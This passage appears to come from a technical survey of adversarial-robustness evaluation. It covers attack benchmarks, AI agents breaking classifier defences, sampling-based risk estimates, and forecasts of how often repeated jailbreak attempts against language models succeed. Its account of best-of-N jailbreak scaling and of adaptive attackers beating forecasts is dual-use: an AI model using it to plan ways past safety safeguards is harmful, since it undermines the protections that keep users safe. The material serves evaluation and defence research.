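Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add about ten percentage points of robustness. Averaging the gradients removes this gain, and the noisy networks then score below the one without noise. The same happened in all 16 versions that Popovic and colleagues tried, including some based on a vision transformer. The checklist missed the problem because it compares attacks with one another. The noise weakened both FGSM and PGD, but PGD still did better, as it should. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but they say even this may not catch every case.

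A more direct check is to run the attack on problems where adversarial examples are known to exist. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this for attacks on language models. They used brute force to find inputs that made a model produce a chosen output, then tested the leading text attacks of the time on the same problems. The attacks often failed, so their failure on other models was poor evidence that those models were robust.

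The known examples can also come from enumeration (as in Huang and colleagues' test of HotFlip), from complete verifiers, or from designers who hide them (as in SoundnessBench). These methods all need a small problem or a specially built network, so an attack that finds the known examples may still fail on a large network that masks its gradients in some other way.

### Scoring attacks against one another

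Nobody knows the true distances for a large network, but we can still measure how close an attack comes to the best result of many attacks. AttackBench, the comparison of gradient-based attacks mentioned earlier, does this with a score called the attack optimality index. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found. These distances give a robust accuracy curve called the attack frontier.

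Let Aₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a measures at budget ε, and let E be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The area under the attack's curve is

Sₐ = ∫₀ᴱ Aₐ(ε) dε

and a smaller area means a stronger attack. With S* for the area under the frontier and A(0) for ordinary accuracy, the index is

optimality(a) = (A(0)·E − Sₐ) / (A(0)·E − S*)

If no attack succeeded, the curve would stay at A(0) and the area under it would be A(0)·E. The index is the area that attack a alone removes from this rectangle (the numerator) as a share of the area that the whole pool removes (the denominator).

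The four invented images from the discussion of combining attacks can serve as an example. The smaller distances were 5, 7, 9 and 6, so E = 9. The network classifies all four images correctly, so each area is the average distance, with anything above 9 counted as 9:

| Attack | Distances, capped at 9 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 9, 9, 6 | 7.25 | 0.78 |
| B | 9, 7, 9, 9 | 8.5 | 0.22 |
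| Both | 5, 7, 9, 6 | 6.75 | 1 |

Scionis and colleagues point out that AttackBench scores each attack separately, with the same number of queries. An attack with a low score may still be useful if it succeeds where the others fail, as B does on the second image, and some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200 queries. The researchers therefore used the index to build the sets of attacks that they compared with AutoAttack. Their program starts with no queries allocated and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra query, until it has allocated a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. A single run can use at most 1,000 queries, but an attack can run again from a new starting point or with a new target class.

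They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The average index on the held-out networks was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17, so the choices carried over well. These are the held-out results, including comparisons with AutoAttack:

| Norm | Average index, 4,000 queries | Average index, 12,000 queries | Networks with index at least AutoAttack's | Networks with robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's |
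|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The last two columns are for 12,000 queries, and the final one uses each norm's standard budget.

The index probably slightly overstates how well the new combinations perform. The frontier consists of results from the same pool of attacks that the combinations draw on, which excludes AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines. The comparison at a single budget avoids both problems, and AutoAttack keeps an average lead of 0.2 percentage points there under L∞.

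Scionis and colleagues rank defences by dividing the area under each network's curve by the area for an imaginary network whose distance on each image is the largest of any network in the set. This defence optimality index covers all budgets at once, so it avoids the changes of rank described earlier, which moved all ten ImageNet networks by at least two places under L∞.

The new ranking still depends heavily on the norm, but adding queries made much less difference. Six of the eight rankings, one for each combination of norm and image collection, had the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

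Scionis and colleagues suggest saving time by rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new network's curve, so it can't beat the established network's current score. But this doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound.

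### A frontier made of known attacks

A frontier shows the best result from the attacks in the pool, which may be far from the best possible. Suppose a third attack finds an adversarial example at distance 4 for the third image above. The frontier then reaches zero at 7 instead of 9, and A's index drops from 0.78 to 0.5 and B's from 0.22 to 0, although neither attack has changed. Before the third attack, A and B together had a perfect score of 1, even though they had missed an example less than half as far away as the one they found.

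Scionis and colleagues accept that their frontiers are empirical and that their ranking of defences depends on which networks are in the set. They therefore fix and publish the reference pool, so that everyone measures new defences against the same frontier. They also store the results of every attack, so anyone adding a new attack only has to run that attack.

This makes scores comparable, but it doesn't make the frontier more accurate. If every attack in the pool has the same weakness, they will all miss the same examples, and the index won't show this. One such weakness is that they all rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues say the pool could include attacks that don't use gradients, but this would require a broader definition of a query.

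### Recording the path of an attack

Another way to investigate a failed attack is to look at its intermediate steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small Fashion-MNIST networks. One had ordinary training, and the other two had trained on PGD examples with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
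|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The attacks raised the loss by similar amounts on the two adversarially trained networks, to averages of 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps. Durgule concludes that the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness, since the two networks differ by 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2. But the recorded attacks had a budget of 0.1, at which the networks are about equally robust, so we would expect similar losses.

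Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step, while many images kept their label through all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy, which counts the images that keep their label through every step of that run of the attack.

The gradients differed more, as Durgule found by measuring how closely each one matched the next in direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2, which had the higher robust accuracy. Erratic gradients may therefore be harmless, or they may have hampered PGD and inflated the figure of 68.2%. Durgule ran only PGD and left AutoAttack for future work, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

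### Planting mislabelled images

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* deliberately creates weak points and then attacks them. Before training, the auditor picks images likely to lie near the decision boundary, using the linear estimate of how low the margin can go within the budget:

margin(x) − ε·‖gradient‖₁

The auditor labels each chosen image, called a canary, with its most likely wrong class, and the network trains on it with that label. If the trained network has learned a canary's false label, the auditor runs 20 steps of PGD to try to make the network predict the true label.

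In the main experiments, canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the L∞ budget was 8/255. The three defences were PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong:

| Defence | Attack success on ordinary images | False labels learned | True labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
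| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three defences look almost the same on ordinary images but differ widely on the canaries. Many canaries were also very easy to attack. With PGD training, half the budget was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries.

The gap between ordinary images and canaries doesn't measure how far a standard evaluation overstates robustness. A canary still shows an object of its original class, so an attack only has to undo an exception the network has memorised. For TRADES, the attack restored 52% of the learned canaries to their original class even when the auditor chose the images and their false labels at random. It succeeded on 39% of ordinary images.

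The audit also covered two defences with robustness guarantees. One was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Its average guaranteed L2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a guaranteed distance, so the audit found no false guarantees.

This kind of audit tests the defence, not the attack. When PGD fails to restore a canary's true label, nobody knows whether a better attack would have succeeded. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench are more useful for testing a search because their designers know each one exists.

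### AI agents that attack defences

AI agents may be able to automate the expert work of designing adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and their co-workers gave language-model agents 75 defences to break, 51 from research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. For each defence, an agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its original accuracy, which anyone can check by running the defence.

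The agents worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best on research code, got this far on the 51 research defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make one gradient step work | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had any gradients to follow. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Gradient masking caused some of the other failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a step it invented, which added up the pixels and gave the attack no useful direction.

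Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores in the conference version of the same paper. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to write new search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they mostly recombined known methods, and the resulting algorithms beat 33 existing attacks at making language models produce random text that the agents had not seen during development.

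## Estimating how common adversarial inputs are by sampling

An attack searches for an adversarial example within the budget, while random sampling can estimate what share of the inputs within the budget are adversarial. When inputs vary by chance, as with camera noise, this share is the probability of a mistake. The share can be close to zero even when an adversarial example lies very near the original image.

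### Why random testing rarely finds an adversarial example

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, lies at an L2 distance of 1 from a decision boundary that is flat nearby. An attack can cross the boundary by moving the image just over 1 unit in the right direction. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 10 is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 10/√3072, or about 0.18, so a sample must land more than 5.5 standard deviations toward the boundary to cross it.

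The probability of this is about 1.5 × 10^−8, or one in 67 million, even though the noise is ten times as long as the change an attack needs. With noise of typical length 2, the probability falls to about 10^−169.

Tests that find no failures still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials would be (1 − 3/N)^N, which is close to e^−3, or 5%. So if N trials produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of 0.3%, and lowering it to 1.5 × 10^−8 takes 200 million. Even with a limit that low, the boundary in the example is only 1 unit away.

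Random testing also can't distinguish between very small rates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the probability is far below 1/N, where N is the number of samples, the estimate is almost always zero, whether the true value is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

### Multilevel splitting

A rare event is easier to measure as a series of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method for this, multilevel splitting, which physicists had used since the 1950s. The score of an input is its smallest margin with the sign reversed, so an input is adversarial when its score reaches zero. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

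P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0 | score ≥ L_(K−1))

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N random inputs from the region and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Record the share of inputs that reach the level, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
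5. Give each copy many small random moves, rejecting any move that leaves the region or drops below the level. (This is the rule for uniform sampling. Other distributions need a slightly different one.)
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the Gaussian example, the score rises with the distance travelled towards the boundary. With perfect sampling, the levels would be:

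| Round | Distance towards the boundary | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 10^−2 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 10^−3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 10^−4 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 10^−5 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 10^−6 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 10^−7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10^−8 |

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per copy, the seven rounds of moves take about 70 million queries. Random testing would need about 6.7 billion to produce a hundred crossings, enough for a standard error of 10%. Splitting's advantage grows as the event gets rarer. For a probability of 10^−16, splitting needs about twice as many queries as before, while random testing needs more than a hundred million times as many.

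If the region contains no adversarial examples, the levels may never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the search when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report a probability of zero.

### Comparisons with random testing and verification

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties to check had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while random testing with 10 billion samples missed eight whose counterexamples were among the rarest. Neither method reported a counterexample for the other 328, which have none, because both have to find an actual input. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random testing.

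The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for random testing with five million samples. The two methods agreed wherever the event was common enough for random testing to measure. For rarer events, Webb and colleagues could only check that the estimates stabilized as they increased the number of moves. CIFAR-10 images needed more moves than MNIST images, which have about a quarter as many input values.

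In another experiment, they tracked an MNIST network during training for provable robustness and compared splitting with the incomplete verifier used in that training. On 50 test images, they counted an image as robust if the estimated share of adversarial inputs fell below e^−250, or about 10^−109. This method can only overcount robust images, because an image with no adversarial examples always passes, whereas the verifier can only undercount them. The verifier ran out of memory at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before the 32nd round of training, but splitting did not.

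Even with a threshold of 10^−109, a network could misclassify every image in a cube with sides 70% as long as those of the L∞ ball and still pass. In 784 dimensions, such a cube fills only 0.7^784 of the ball, or about 10^−121.

### CLEVER: estimating the distance from sampled gradients

Sampling can also estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example without finding one. As explained in the first section, this distance is at least the margin divided by the largest gradient norm nearby. Weng and colleagues estimate that norm from random samples and call the resulting score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For an input x of class c, it is

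CLEVER(x) = min over j ≠ c of min( (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L̂ⱼ , R )

where R is the radius of the ball from which the samples come, and L̂ⱼ is the estimated maximum gradient norm of the margin over class j.

The largest norm in a sample is usually below the true maximum, which would make the score too high. Weng and colleagues correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest of many independent random values, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end:

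G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

Here c is a shape parameter, not a class. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 points, keep the largest gradient norm in each batch, fit this curve to the 500 maxima, and use the fitted endpoint a as L̂ⱼ.

The curve fitted the sampled maxima well, but it can't reveal a steep region that no sample reached. If such a region fills a millionth of the ball, there is a 60% chance that all 512,000 points miss it.

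Weng and colleagues compared the scores with distances found by attacks, which a valid lower bound cannot exceed. On two photograph classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the score exceeded the L2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for at most 4% of images. On Inception-v3, another photograph classifier, it did so for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though usually by a small amount. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the second most likely class was 0.599, more than twice the average distance of 0.262 at which the attack found adversarial examples.

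### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER fails when gradients are masked, just as attacks do. His counterexample, a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, resembles the rounding classifier in the previous section. At x = 0.72, the rounding classifier has a margin of 0.15 and its boundary is 0.17 away, but every sampled gradient is zero. Dividing the margin by zero gives an infinite distance, which CLEVER caps at R.

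A staircase function violates CLEVER's assumption that the function has a Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which satisfies it. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them. He also noted that computers round numbers, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. As he pointed out, CLEVER only estimates a bound. Its score doesn't show when ramps or jumps have affected the estimate, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust.

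Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer can use BPDA to get past the staircase, as attackers do. In the rounding example, BPDA gives a slope of 1 and therefore a score of 0.15, just below the true distance.

They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when they reduced the colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 when they compressed the images as JPEGs, so the masking no longer raised the score.

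The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about. It doesn't warn of accidental masking, and the score is still an estimate.

CLEVER is also slow. In *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that it took 196 to 331 seconds per ImageNet image. Their score took at most 0.13 seconds and better separated the images that an attack could change from those it couldn't. But their score uses the steps of the attack whose success it predicts, whereas CLEVER doesn't depend on any attack.

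### Repeated attempts on language models

Nobody can enumerate the prompts a language model might receive, so evaluators sample them. The model's replies usually vary at random too, so a request that it refuses a hundred times may succeed on the next attempt. If a harmful request succeeds with probability θ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The attack success rate at N attempts is the average of this probability over all requests.

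The average θ is not enough to predict how this rate grows. Suppose θ is 1% for every request in one set, while in another it is 1.99% for half the requests and 0.01% for the rest. Both sets have an average of 1%, but they soon diverge:

| Attempts per request | All at 1% | Half at 1.99%, half at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% |

At large N, the result depends on the requests that are hardest to break, and a small test gives the least information about those. If none of 100 attempts at a request succeeds, the simplest estimate of θ is zero, which implies that no attempt ever will.

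Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then falls roughly as N^−α, where α describes how many requests have a θ near zero. From a test with n attempts, they predict

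1 − rate(N) = (1 − rate(n)) · (n/N)^α

If 20% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% will remain after 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three automated attackers, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the results for 1,000. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate. In one combination, the true rate was 92.6%, the simple estimate was 77.2% and the new estimate was 89.4%. The new estimate's largest error was about 6 points.

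The choice of judge could matter more than the forecasting error. With the same attacker and model, the measured success rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The ranking of attackers also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt but a higher rate with 15 attempts.

Earlier forecasts often fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this could predict success rates above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and the curve's slope may change as attempts increase. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, but spend more of their samples on the requests with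 the fewest successes. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem, though that is too few to measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had seen faster, exponential growth at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. A finite set has a hardest request, and once N is large enough that this request matters most, the share of requests that still fail falls exponentially.

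### Forecasting failures that a test has not seen

A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive millions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful output, even if it never did so in the test. It extrapolates from the ten highest values, assuming that −log p for the worst prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the highest p is 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for the highest p is 10^−2 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 among 100,000.

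They tested forecasts for Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. The table compares this method with fitting a log-normal curve to all the test prompts. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Average error, ten highest values | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
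| Highest p among all prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the average error for the highest p was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5.

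The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply multilevel splitting to a narrower problem, estimating the probability that a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so they change the activations in the model's last layer instead. They fit a distribution to these activations, and any mismatch between the fitted and real distributions biases the estimate.

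Parulekar and Liu used small models with one, two or four layers, for which earlier researchers had measured the true token probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs. For tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, methods that searched over text often returned zero. An older activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting did better than the older activation method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one measure. The older method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might.

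### Chance failures and deliberate ones

An average failure rate is useful when nobody is choosing the inputs. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose manufacturer can't expect a perfect classifier but has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. If noise like that in the Gaussian example affected every frame of a camera recording 30 frames a second, the classifier would make a mistake about once every 26 days. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have one about every 37 minutes. The distance to the boundary isn't enough to calculate these figures, because they also depend on the amount of noise and the number of images the cars process.

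An adversary chooses inputs rather than drawing them from that distribution. In the same example, a single gradient gives the direction to the boundary, and a step of slightly more than 1 unit in that direction always causes a mistake. The probability of 1.5 × 10^−8 is correct for noise but irrelevant to this attacker. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more in such cases, and that their method can miss adversarial examples that occupy too little of the region.

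Someone who can only repeat random attempts falls between these cases. If the attempts are independent, the success rate at N attempts is a good estimate of that person's chances. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who use earlier replies to choose their next prompt, and Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from refusals violates both assumptions and may succeed much sooner than forecast.
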